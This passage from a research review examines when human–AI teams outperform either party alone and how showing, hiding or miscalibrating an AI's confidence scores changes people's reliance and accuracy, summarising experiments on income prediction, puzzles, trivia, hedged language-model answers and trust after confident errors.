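| Poor weighting | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Better weighting | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.53 |
| More varied losses | 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.45 |

In every row, the person's average loss is 0.75 and the AI's is 0.50. When the person relies on the AI for the wrong type, the combination does worse than either alone. With better weighting, it beats the person but not the AI. The same imperfect weighting gives complementary performance only in the last row, where each party is much better than the other on one type. But the combined loss on type 2 is then 0.46, worse than the 0.35 the person would have alone. Donahue and colleagues point out that this is a question of fairness if the types correspond to groups of people.

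Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give an exact condition for yes-or-no decisions. Assume that the final decision follows the shared answer whenever the person and the AI agree. The combination can then differ from the AI only where the person overrules it, so

combined accuracy − AI's accuracy = share of cases where the person rightly overrules the AI − share where the person wrongly overrules it.

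Similarly, the combination beats the person alone only if switching to the AI's answer is right more often than wrong. Complementary performance occurs exactly when both conditions hold.

The researchers checked this condition on seven sets of medical decisions in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis, and then made a final decision. In three sets, clinicians and AI together were more accurate than either alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who were wrong more often than right when they overruled it. With knee scans, for example, radiologists were right in 202 of the 440 cases where they kept their own answer over the AI's.

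Campagner and colleagues call this a dominance trap, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But in their data the clinicians lost more by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice, which suggests a different explanation. Radiologists whose first answer was right kept it in 202 of the 223 cases where the AI was wrong, but those whose first answer was wrong switched in only 46 of the 284 cases where the AI was right. The other three sets show the same pattern.

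A person who is unsure how good the AI is needs even more favourable conditions. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a rational person who estimates a quantity and wants to be certain of not losing by using the AI's estimate. If the person knew exactly how the AI's estimates relate to the truth, any new information in them would help. If the person knows only that the relation is at least somewhat positive, a gain is still guaranteed when the two parties' errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. When the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only if

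γ < δ × (share of the variance in the person's estimates that is error).

Here γ is the largest covariance that the person considers possible between their own errors and the AI's, and δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth. With δ = 0.5 and an error share of 0.4, γ would have to be below 0.2. More accurate people have a smaller error share, so the limit on γ is lower for them. Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated on forecasting and social-science questions. Asking the models to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

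### What the theory assumes about people

The simple rule requires people to know how often they are right. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time but believes the figure is 85%. This person rejects an AI answer with a calibrated score of 0.80 and loses 10 percentage points of accuracy on such cases. Correcting the AI's scores would not help, because the error is in the person's self-confidence.

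Alignment requires less of people, because their self-confidence has to be stable but not numerically accurate. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that people have a few distinct levels of confidence, which they form before they see the AI's score. If a doctor's "high" changes meaning after a run of mistakes, or if the doctor reports confidence carelessly, scores fitted to the old levels may no longer be aligned.

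The theory also assumes that people consistently become more willing to say yes as the score rises. The data from the four tasks support this, since people shifted their confidence further towards "yes" when the AI's score was higher, whatever their initial confidence. But this doesn't show that they shifted it by the right amount. The optimal policies also assume that people know how bad each mistake would be, aim for the best average result, and know or can learn how the AI's errors relate to their own.

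A better-calibrated score may bring no benefit in an experiment for several reasons. Recalibration may not have moved any score across the point where people would change their decision, the AI and the participants may have made the same mistakes, or the participants may have misjudged their own accuracy. To tell these explanations apart, the experimenter has to record each participant's answer and their confidence in it before showing them the AI's answer and score.

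## Experiments that show or hide the AI's confidence

The most direct way to test whether a confidence score helps people is to show it to some of them, hide it from others, and compare their decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) ran such an experiment in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, and several later studies build on it. Seeing the score affected when people relied on the AI, but the researchers found no improvement in decision accuracy.

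### Income prediction with and without the score

Participants read eight facts about a person from the 1994 US census, such as age, occupation and years of education, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Beside each fact they saw how many people out of ten with that attribute earned more than $50,000. They gave their own answer, saw information from the AI, and then chose either their own answer or the AI's. They gained 5 cents for a correct final answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one.

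The researchers recruited 72 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and divided them into eight groups of nine. The groups differed in whether they saw the AI's confidence, whether they saw its answer before deciding to use it, and whether the AI's inputs included the person's marital status, which the participants always knew. Everyone did 20 practice cases and 40 main ones, with feedback after each.

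Zhang and colleagues checked that the model was well calibrated. They drew equal numbers of cases from five ranges of confidence between 50% and 100%, so the sample had more uncertain cases than usual. The AI was 75% accurate on this sample, compared with 84% on ordinary test data. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own.

The main measure of reliance was how often participants switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed with it or, in the groups that couldn't see the answer, how often they handed the decision to the AI. Without the confidence score, people switched about equally often at every level of AI confidence. With the score, they switched more often when it was above 80% and apparently less often when it was below 60%. This change of pattern was statistically significant (F(4,256) = 15.8, p < 0.001) and was the same whether or not people could see the AI's answer.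 Telling them that the AI lacked marital status data made no significant difference to how much they relied on it.

The score therefore improved trust calibration, but the accuracy of the final decisions did not differ significantly between people who saw it and those who did not. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between the cases that were hard for the AI and those that were hard for people. When the AI's confidence was high, people usually agreed with it already, so they had few answers to switch. When its confidence was low, people were no better than the AI, so rejecting its answer did not help.

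A short calculation shows how little accuracy could have changed. In a yes-or-no task, whenever the person and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. If people switch in a share s of disagreements, without knowing which party is right, then

final accuracy = person's accuracy + s × (AI's accuracy − person's accuracy).

The next table applies this at each level of confidence. The numbers are invented, but as in the experiment, the person is less accurate than the AI at every level, and the averages for both match the experiment's.

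| AI's confidence | AI right | Person right | Switches, score hidden | Switches, score shown | Final accuracy, hidden | Final accuracy, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 55% | 53% | 50% | 40% | 54.0% | 53.8% |
| 0.65 | 65% | 58% | 50% | 50% | 61.5% | 61.5% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 65% | 50% | 50% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 0.85 | 85% | 71% | 50% | 70% | 78.0% | 80.8% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 78% | 50% | 80% | 86.5% | 91.6% |
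| Average | 75% | 65% | 50% | 58% | 70.0% | 71.5% |

A large change in reliance raises accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. If the person were instead right 65% of the time at every confidence level, which would make them better than the AI on its least confident answers, the same change in reliance would raise accuracy by 2.8 points.

The experiment was too small to detect such gains reliably. The 36 people who saw the score made 1,440 decisions in total, as did the 36 who did not. At this sample size, chance can shift the difference in accuracy by about 3 percentage points either way, and differences between individuals add to that. The result is therefore compatible with a small benefit or a small loss. The evidence on reliance is stronger, because each participant made decisions at every level of confidence and the change in their pattern of reliance was large.

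### Explanations compared with a score

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether an explanation could serve the same purpose as the score. Nine new participants saw a bar chart of how much each fact had pushed the AI's prediction towards "above $50,000" or "below". The researchers thought that no bar might stand out when a prediction was uncertain, and that people could take this as a sign to be careful.

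They compared these nine people with the matching groups of nine from the first experiment. People who saw the explanation switched about as often whether the AI's confidence was high or low, as did people who saw only the answer, and overall switching did not differ significantly between these two groups (p = 0.66). People who saw the score switched more often than either of the other groups. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups, but with nine people in each, the comparison could have missed a small or moderate effect.

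Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people for a much larger comparison of explanations and scores. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. One group worked alone, another saw the AI's answer and confidence, and the rest also saw explanations, such as highlighted words or a short argument for the answer. About 100 people remained in each group after screening. The researchers recalibrated the AI's scores for the reviews and picked examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, 84% for reviews and 65% for the LSAT.

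On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, better than people or the AI alone. Adding an explanation gave 88%. On the other two tasks, people working with the AI also did better than either alone, but explanations gave no significant benefit. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled.

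The AI's confidence scores were very informative about the beer reviews. It got 24 of 25 right in the half where it was more confident and 18 of 25 in the other half. People working alone were usually 82% accurate. If the reviews in the less confident half were no harder for them than the others, someone who followed the AI in the more confident half and worked alone in the other would average 89%. The observed accuracy was also 89%, although people may have reached it in another way. Under the same assumption, people were more accurate than the AI on its less confident answers (82% versus 72%), so they had a better chance of correcting it than the participants in the income experiment did.

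But this experiment cannot show that the score caused the improvement. Everyone who saw the AI's answer also saw its confidence, so the answer alone might have helped just as much.

### What the score adds to the answer

Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, compared showing the AI's answer alone with showing its confidence score too. They used the same census data but raised the income threshold to $100,000 to allow for inflation. Their 112 participants gave their own answer and their confidence in it before seeing the AI's. Two further groups also saw how often the AI recognised each income class correctly, and one of these saw explanations as well.

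The researchers chose the 16 main cases so that a quarter fell into each combination of high or low human confidence and high or low AI confidence. Therefore, the cases that were hard for people were not always hard for the AI. People's final accuracy was significantly above the AI's 75% when they saw its confidence score with its answer, but not when they saw the answer alone.

This result favours showing the score, but less strongly than it appears to, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another do not establish a difference between the groups. Accuracy also improved when people were unsure and the AI was confident, even in the group that never saw the AI's confidence. Those people may have taken advice when they felt unsure, which is a sensible strategy when many of the cases they find hard are easy for the AI.

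*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on two other tasks, with 20 people in each group. The tasks were finding the missing panel of a visual pattern and answering LSAT questions. The researchers selected ten items, six of which the AI answered correctly. Some groups saw the AI's probability for every possible answer as well as the answer it chose.

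On the visual puzzles, people alone were right 24.6% of the time. The AI's answer raised accuracy to between 53.5% and 60.5%, depending on what accompanied it. The group that saw the probabilities did best, but no group that saw the AI's answer differed significantly from another. On the LSAT questions, the probabilities did not help at all:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Final accuracy |
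|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the probabilities corrected somewhat more wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. With 20 people per group, both differences could be due to chance. The language model's explanations led to significantly higher accuracy than any other support. This contrasts with the results of Bansal and colleagues, who wrote the expert explanations that Cohen and colleagues reused. The newer explanations came from ChatGPT-5, so their quality may account for the difference, but a larger study would be needed to show how general the benefit is.

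Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate answers to the visual puzzles would have been under a simple rule based on the probabilities. The rule accepts the AI's answer when its two highest probabilities are far enough apart, and otherwise keeps the answer of the participant who saw the probabilities. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. The rule would have accepted 95.0% of the AI's right answers instead of 75.8%, and this gain outweighs the drop in the share of wrong answers corrected, from 37.5% to 31.2%. Participants therefore did not fully use the information in the probabilities they saw. The researchers devised the rule after the experiment, so it might do less well on new puzzles.

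### Confidence compared with a track record

People who use an AI repeatedly also learn how often it is right. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, studied how this knowledge combines with the AI's confidence score. Participants read profiles from real speed-dating events and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. They answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence, answered again, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right. The experiment had 40 cases in two blocks of 20.

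The eight groups saw AIs that differed in their general level of confidence, the accuracy that the researchers stated at the start, and the accuracy that participants observed. Confidence affected how likely people thought the AI was to be right, but had no reliable effect on whether they followed it or how much they said they trusted it. Stated and observed accuracy affected all three. The next table gives Rechkemmer and Yin's effect sizes, which are roughly the share of the variation in each measure that a factor explains.

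| Measure | AI's confidence | Stated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the AI's answer is right | 0.111 | 0.016 |
| Final answer agrees with the AI's | 0.003 (not significant) | 0.007 |
| Switching to the AI's answer | 0.005 (not significant) | 0.008 |
| Self-reported trust | 0.000 (not significant) | 0.035 |

Neither confidence nor stated accuracy explains even 1% of the variation in what people did. Their effects on switching are too close (p = 0.080 and p = 0.032) to give much support to the claim that stated accuracy matters and confidence does not. The evidence is clearer that a score can change what people believe about an answer much more than what they do with it.

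These findings are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose participants saw one AI whose confidence scores varied from case to case. Rechkemmer and Yin compared people who saw a generally confident AI with people who saw a generally unconfident one. Someone can ignore an AI's general level of confidence, or adjust to it, and still switch to its answer more often when its score is unusually high.

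Experienced people working with several AIs used confidence scores even less. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organised trivia tournaments for 23 skilled players and 16 AI agents built by different developers. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time.

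One researcher watched recordings of the discussions and noted the reason for each revised answer. Players made 54.8% of the revisions because the AIs agreed with each other, and those revisions were always right. They made 35.0% because of their own knowledge. Confidence scores guided 2.2% of revisions, and 52.3% of those were right. The 52.3% figure is based on few revisions, and players may have used the scores without mentioning them.

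They had good reason to be wary of the scores, because the agents did not share a common scale. Asked which element lies midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one agent answered carbon with 93% confidence and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. When people and AIs disagreed, choosing by the AIs' confidence was about as accurate as guessing. Each system's scores can be good at separating its own right answers from its wrong ones and still be useless for choosing between systems.

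On other questions, the AIs could answer without consulting the team, but the team could mute an AI for the rest of the game. An AI's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether the team muted it. The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting AIs than they would have by leaving them active. They gained 79% of what perfect foresight would have allowed, although only 9% of the mutings came at the best moment. The tournament shows that people can learn a good deal from results alone about when to delegate, but it was not an experiment on confidence, since nobody varied or hid the scores.

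### The AI's confidence and the person's own

Several of these experiments suggest that people's self-confidence affects their reliance on the AI more than the AI's confidence score does. Papantonis and Belle's participants reported relying on the AI 7.8% less when they felt sure of their own answer, but only 2.4% more when the AI's confidence was high. In Cohen and colleagues' study of 27 people, each extra point of self-confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer. If the AI's score also changes people's self-confidence, it can affect their decisions in ways its designers did not intend.

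In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that people's self-confidence drifts towards the confidence an AI displays. Each of the 270 participants made 120 income predictions in three stages of 40, stating their self-confidence each time. They worked alone in the first and third stages. In the second, they saw the answers and confidence of an AI that was right 80% of the time and 80.4% confident on average.

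The gap between people's average self-confidence and the AI's narrowed in the second stage. In the third stage, when the AI was no longer present, the gap was still narrower than at the start. The standardized reductions, which divide the change by the spread between people, were 0.42 in the second stage and 0.30 in the third. The narrowing was similar whether the AI advised people, shared the decision with them or made the decision itself while they watched. Feedback on each answer weakened the effect, and people who received feedback showed no significant narrowing by the third stage.

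People's accuracy did not change, so the drift in their confidence towards the AI's made many of them worse calibrated. They were right 64% of the time without the AI's help. In the second stage, 201 of the 270 people were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards the AI's confidence took theirs further from their accuracy. In the first stage, more accurate people were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but this relationship had almost disappeared in the later stages.

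A person whose self-confidence drifts from 0.70 to 0.78 may start to reject calibrated AI answers scored 0.74, even if their own answers are right only 64% of the time. Li and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Among people whom the AI advised, those whose self-confidence was worse calibrated more often kept a wrong answer when the AI's was right (a correlation of 0.34), and their final decisions were less accurate (−0.22). When a rule automatically chose the answer of whichever was more confident, the person or the AI, poor calibration correlated more strongly with final accuracy (−0.43).

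These correlations do not prove that the drift caused worse decisions. When nearly everyone is overconfident, less accurate people tend to have larger calibration errors, and they would make more mistakes even if self-confidence had no influence on decisions. The experiment also had no group that worked with an AI whose confidence was hidden, so some of the change may come from working with an AI rather than from seeing its confidence.

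### Percentages, frequencies and words

The effect of a score may also depend on its format. Zhang and colleagues told participants that the AI was right "N times out of 10" on similar people, because earlier research had found frequencies easier to understand than probabilities. They rounded N to a whole number, so scores of 0.86 and 0.94 looked the same, and 0.96 became "10 times out of 10". Seeing a perfect record may have encouraged people to switch to the AI's prediction when scores were highest. Bansal and colleagues showed exact percentages such as 62.7%, and Cohen and colleagues showed a probability for every option. None of these experiments compared a percentage with a frequency on the same task, so their different results provide little evidence about which format is better.

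He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* that familiar analogies helped people understand an AI's overall accuracy but did not necessarily improve their reliance on it or team performance.

Language models usually express uncertainty in words, which readers have to translate into a likelihood. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured how often people relied on answers with different opening phrases.

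| Opening phrase | Relied on |
|---|---|
| I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's | 8% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I would answer it's | 68% |
| I'm pretty confident it's | 84% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

People almost always rejected answers introduced with "not 100% sure", even though the phrase could literally mean 95% sure. The phrase "I'm not sure" was also by far the most common hedge in the chat models' own output. If a model used such phrases for answers with a 60% chance of being right, readers who could not do better alone would lose nearly all the benefit of those answers. The results for phrases in the middle of the scale are less certain. All the percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could easily be chance.

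Readers also judge confidence from features that have nothing to do with accuracy. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a language model's explanation of its answer and estimate the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' ordinary explanations. They were also worse than the models' token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

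In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and opened them with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When this wording matched the model's token probability, people's estimates were closer to the truth, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The amount of overestimation may not be typical, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and accuracy was only 50% to 63%. The improvement from matching the wording is more likely to generalise, provided the model's internal score separates right from wrong answers well.

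In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 210 participants read recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI which puzzle piece to place. They decided whether to accept each placement, and most could not see the board. The AI had chosen the right piece only about 36% of the time. The last column of the table combines the two acceptance rates, counting any response other than acceptance as a rejection.

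| AI's message | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted | Placements handled appropriately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0% | 78.3% | 43% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 56% |
| Description, with hedges on wrong placements | 73.7% | 36.4% | 67% |
| Description, with hedges where the model was unsure | 60.1% | 50.2% | 54% |

In the third row, the researchers used the correct answers to put hedges on about half of the wrong placements, which no real system could do. In the fourth, they added the same hedges whenever the model's probabilities were spread widely over the pieces. Of those hedges, 69% fell on wrong placements, only slightly more than the 64% expected from random hedging. People then accepted fewer right placements and did no better overall than with the description alone. They responded to hedges as intended in both cases, but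 the model's uncertainty did not identify its mistakes. The description required no estimate of uncertainty and let people check the AI's choice against the instruction.

### Why reliance can change without accuracy

When experimenters randomly choose which participants see the AI's confidence score, a difference in reliance between the groups is good evidence that the score caused it. The accuracy of the final decisions is harder to interpret because it also depends on what would have happened if people had relied on the AI more or less. A score can lead people to follow the AI at exactly the right times and still improve accuracy only slightly if the AI's answers and their own are about equally good.

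In the income experiment of Zhang and colleagues, the AI was more accurate than people at every level of confidence. The best policy based on its score alone was therefore to follow it every time, which gives 75% accuracy. Bansal and colleagues list the accuracy of people and AI together in that study as 73%. Better use of the score could have added only about 2 points, so the result reflects the task more than people's ability to use confidence.

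On Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, a simple rule applied to the same probabilities would have added 9 points. The display therefore gave people enough information to do better, but they did not use it well. Researchers need this kind of comparison to tell whether a score contains little useful information or people are using it poorly. The comparison requires some cases where following the AI is clearly right and others where it is clearly wrong.

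Scores from earlier cases can affect people's self-confidence even when a study records it before showing the current score, as Papantonis and Belle did. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the AI's confidence affected how sure people felt on later cases, before they had seen the AI's answers to those cases. A study that shows people many scored answers therefore needs a group that sees the same answers without scores, so that researchers can separate the effect of each score from the gradual change in self-confidence.

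## Experiments that change how well calibrated the shown confidence is

Zhang and colleagues compared people who saw a confidence score with people who did not, which tests whether showing the score helps. To test whether a better calibrated score would help more, researchers have to change the confidence shown while keeping the AI's answers the same. In most of these experiments, people did worse when the confidence shown did not match the AI's accuracy, but in one they did better when the confidence was exaggerated.

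### Confidence that matches single answers

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The "AI" was a script that gave the right answer to ten of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone had solved about 26% of them.

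The researchers call the confidence calibrated if it was high on a right answer or low on a wrong one, and miscalibrated if the reverse was true. The confidence was calibrated on eight puzzles, miscalibrated on seven and medium on five.

| | Confidence matched the answer | Confidence did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Appropriate reliance | 0.47 | 0.25 |
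| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 |

Appropriate reliance is the share of cases in which people responded well to the advice, for example by correcting their own mistake or rejecting the AI's mistake. The last two rows are odds ratios. Automation bias compares how often people gave up a right answer after wrong advice with how often they kept it. Conservatism bias compares how often people stayed wrong after right advice with how often they corrected themselves. A value above 1 means the harmful response was more common. People who had solved a puzzle therefore usually kept their answer even when the AI was confidently wrong. Right advice shown with low confidence did more harm, because people mostly rejected it.

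The usual definition of calibration applies to groups of answers, not single ones. If "low confidence" means 30%, a calibrated AI gets three out of ten such answers right, but the scheme used here would count those three as miscalibrated. The scheme mainly measures discrimination, which is whether right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones. Psychologists call this metacognitive sensitivity, as do Fregosi and colleagues.

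All the participants saw the same AI. On 8 of 15 puzzles, barely better than chance, its confidence was high when its answer was right or low when its answer was wrong. The two columns therefore compare puzzles where a nearly uninformative score happened to match the AI's correctness with puzzles where it did not. Anyone who followed the labels would do well on the first set and badly on the second, so the gap is good evidence that people followed them. It does not show that recalibrating a model would add 18 points, because relabelling scores cannot move high confidence from wrong answers to right ones. The average gain across the 15 puzzles was about 12 points. Accepting every suggestion on all 20 puzzles would have added about 24, going by the accuracy in the pilot.

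The two sets also contained different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order, so differences in difficulty may have contributed to the gap. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend random ordering in future studies.

### Confidence that is too high or too low on average

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the AI's average confidence instead. Their 126 participants judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, first alone and then with the AI's answer and confidence. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, with 42 people in each group. Working alone, participants were right 65.1% of the time.

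Participants practised on ten photographs, said whether they thought the AI was unconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and then judged 30 more. They received no feedback. In a second experiment, the researchers told 126 new participants during the practice round which type of AI they had, whether each answer was right, and how accurate the AI had been overall.

In the next table, misuse is the researchers' measure of following wrong advice, and disuse is their measure of rejecting right advice.

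| AI's average confidence | Help during practice | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | No | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | No | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 points |
| 60% | Yes | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | Yes | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | Yes | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 points |

An overconfident AI led people without help to follow more wrong advice, and an underconfident one led them to reject more right advice. Each lowered their accuracy by about 5 points. People with the well-calibrated AI reached about 77% accuracy, higher than they or the AI could reach alone.

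Only 29% of people with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one correctly identified the miscalibration, fewer than the third expected from guessing. Most thought the confidence was about right.

With help, about three-quarters of participants identified the problem, but their decisions were no more accurate. People with the overconfident AI followed wrong advice less often than before but rejected correct advice more often, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. They also trusted the AI's predictions less, although its accuracy had not changed. People with the underconfident AI also trusted its predictions less, even though the warning meant that its answers were better than its scores suggested.

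The wording of the warning may have contributed. To explain overconfidence, it described an AI that reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points when the real gap was 10. Someone who subtracted 20 points from an average score of 80% would have estimated the AI's accuracy at 60%, which is 10 points too low. The experiment also combined the warning with the feedback, so it cannot show the effect of either alone.

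Li and colleagues came closer to testing calibration than Fregosi and colleagues did, but their definition compares only average confidence with overall accuracy. An AI that was right 70% of the time could give its wrong answers a confidence of 0.85 and its right ones about 0.64, and it would still count as well calibrated because its confidence averaged 0.70. The results therefore apply to scores that are too high or too low on average, not to errors at particular confidence levels.

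### A few confident errors

Unlike the previous two studies, *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) followed how trust changes after people discover a confident mistake. In a betting game, participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and immediately learned the outcome. The questions had invented premises, such as a painting discovered in a hidden vault, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

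The AI was normally right 70% of the time, and it showed a confidence of 45% to 85% when right and 20% to 55% when wrong. For one group, it answered questions 11 to 15 wrongly with at least 70% confidence, then returned to normal for the last 45 questions. This group bet 5 cents on average and got 78% of judgements right, compared with 7 cents and 89% for a control group that saw no such errors.

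The researchers also varied the number of confident errors. The next table covers the questions after those errors.

| Confident errors | Average bet, to question 40 | Average bet, later | Judgements right, to question 40 | Judgements right, later | Total winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | 193¢ |
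| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 118¢ |

After five or more errors, people's judgements of which answers to believe improved again in the last 20 questions, but their bets hardly rose. This caution cost them money, because gains and losses were equal and so the most profitable bet was always the full 10 cents on the likelier outcome. But participants had reason to be cautious, since they could not know that the run of errors was over.

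A single error did not have a statistically significant effect on bets. The order of the rows is also somewhat noisy, because people who saw three errors won slightly more than those who saw one.

Right answers shown with very low confidence damaged trust less than confident errors did. People won about 4.2 cents per question after five such answers, compared with 4.0 after five confident errors and 5.2 in the control group. Mistrust also spread between topics. When confident errors appeared only in the mathematics questions or only in the trivia questions, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other.

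### Learning to correct the score

People can also learn to correct a score that is wrong in a consistent way. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched moving dots for one second, saw the AI's answer about which colour had more dots, and judged whether it was right. There were always equal numbers of each colour, so the only useful clue was the AI's confidence. The AI was right half the time, and participants learned the outcome after each of 50 trials.

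The groups saw different confidence scores. In the "standard" condition, right answers usually had scores above 50% and wrong answers had scores below it. The overconfident condition shifted all the scores up, the underconfident condition shifted them down, and the reversed condition gave wrong answers the higher scores.

| Condition | Accuracy, first 10 trials | Accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
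| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People whose AI showed consistently too much or too little confidence ended up as accurate as those with the standard AI. Reversed scores were much harder to use. In the last 20 trials, 44% of people given reversed scores failed to get above 60% accuracy, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. They mostly learned to ignore the scores instead of reversing them.

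Even the standard scores were not calibrated in the strict sense. Li and Steyvers drew the logit of the confidence from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a mean of 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. Right and wrong answers were equally common, so Bayes' rule gives

log-odds that the answer is right = 8 × logit of the score.

A calibrated score would have a multiplier of 1. With confidence rounded to the nearest 10%, answers shown with 60% confidence were right about 96% of the time, and those shown with 40% were right about 4% of the time. Answers with scores above 50% had an average confidence of about 72% but were right about 98% of the time. The scores were far too close to 50%, and a temperature of 1/8 would have calibrated them. People in the standard condition had to learn this too, which helps explain why they started at 62%, although a simple cut-off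 at 50% would have given about 97%.

The researchers describe the learning with a model in which a person translates the score into a belief about the answer:

log-odds of the belief = b + w × logit of the score.

Here b is the person's baseline trust and w is their sensitivity to the score. After each outcome, both change in proportion to the outcome (1 or 0) minus the person's belief. With the overconfident AI, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 and w rose from about 0.5 to almost 3. At these average values, people would at first have believed any answer scored above roughly 25%, and by the end only those above roughly 66%. The best cut-off was about 75%.

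The model may also explain why confident errors are so damaging. Suppose a person believes an answer has an 85% chance of being right. With the learning rates estimated for the overconfident AI, a wrong answer lowers b by 0.46 × 0.85 = 0.39, whereas a right one raises it by only 0.29 × 0.15 = 0.04, so it takes about nine confident right answers to make up for one confident error. In the betting game, the AI changed its behaviour for five questions and then returned to normal, so people had to unlearn what they had learned from those errors. In the dots experiment, where the pattern never changed, the same kind of learning helped people.

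### When feedback is late or absent

This kind of learning requires people to find out whether answers were right. Without that feedback, b and w do not change in the model because there is no surprise. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is delayed or missing. Their 50 trials took place in a single session of about nine minutes.

Without feedback, people can compare the AI's answers with their own, but this is a poor way to judge its calibration. In the city experiment, people were right 65% of the time and the AI 70%. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the two wrong cities, they would agree on about 51% of the photographs. A person who treated their own answers as the truth would therefore judge even the underconfident AI, whose confidence averaged 60%, to be overconfident. Most participants, however, seem to have taken the scores at face value.

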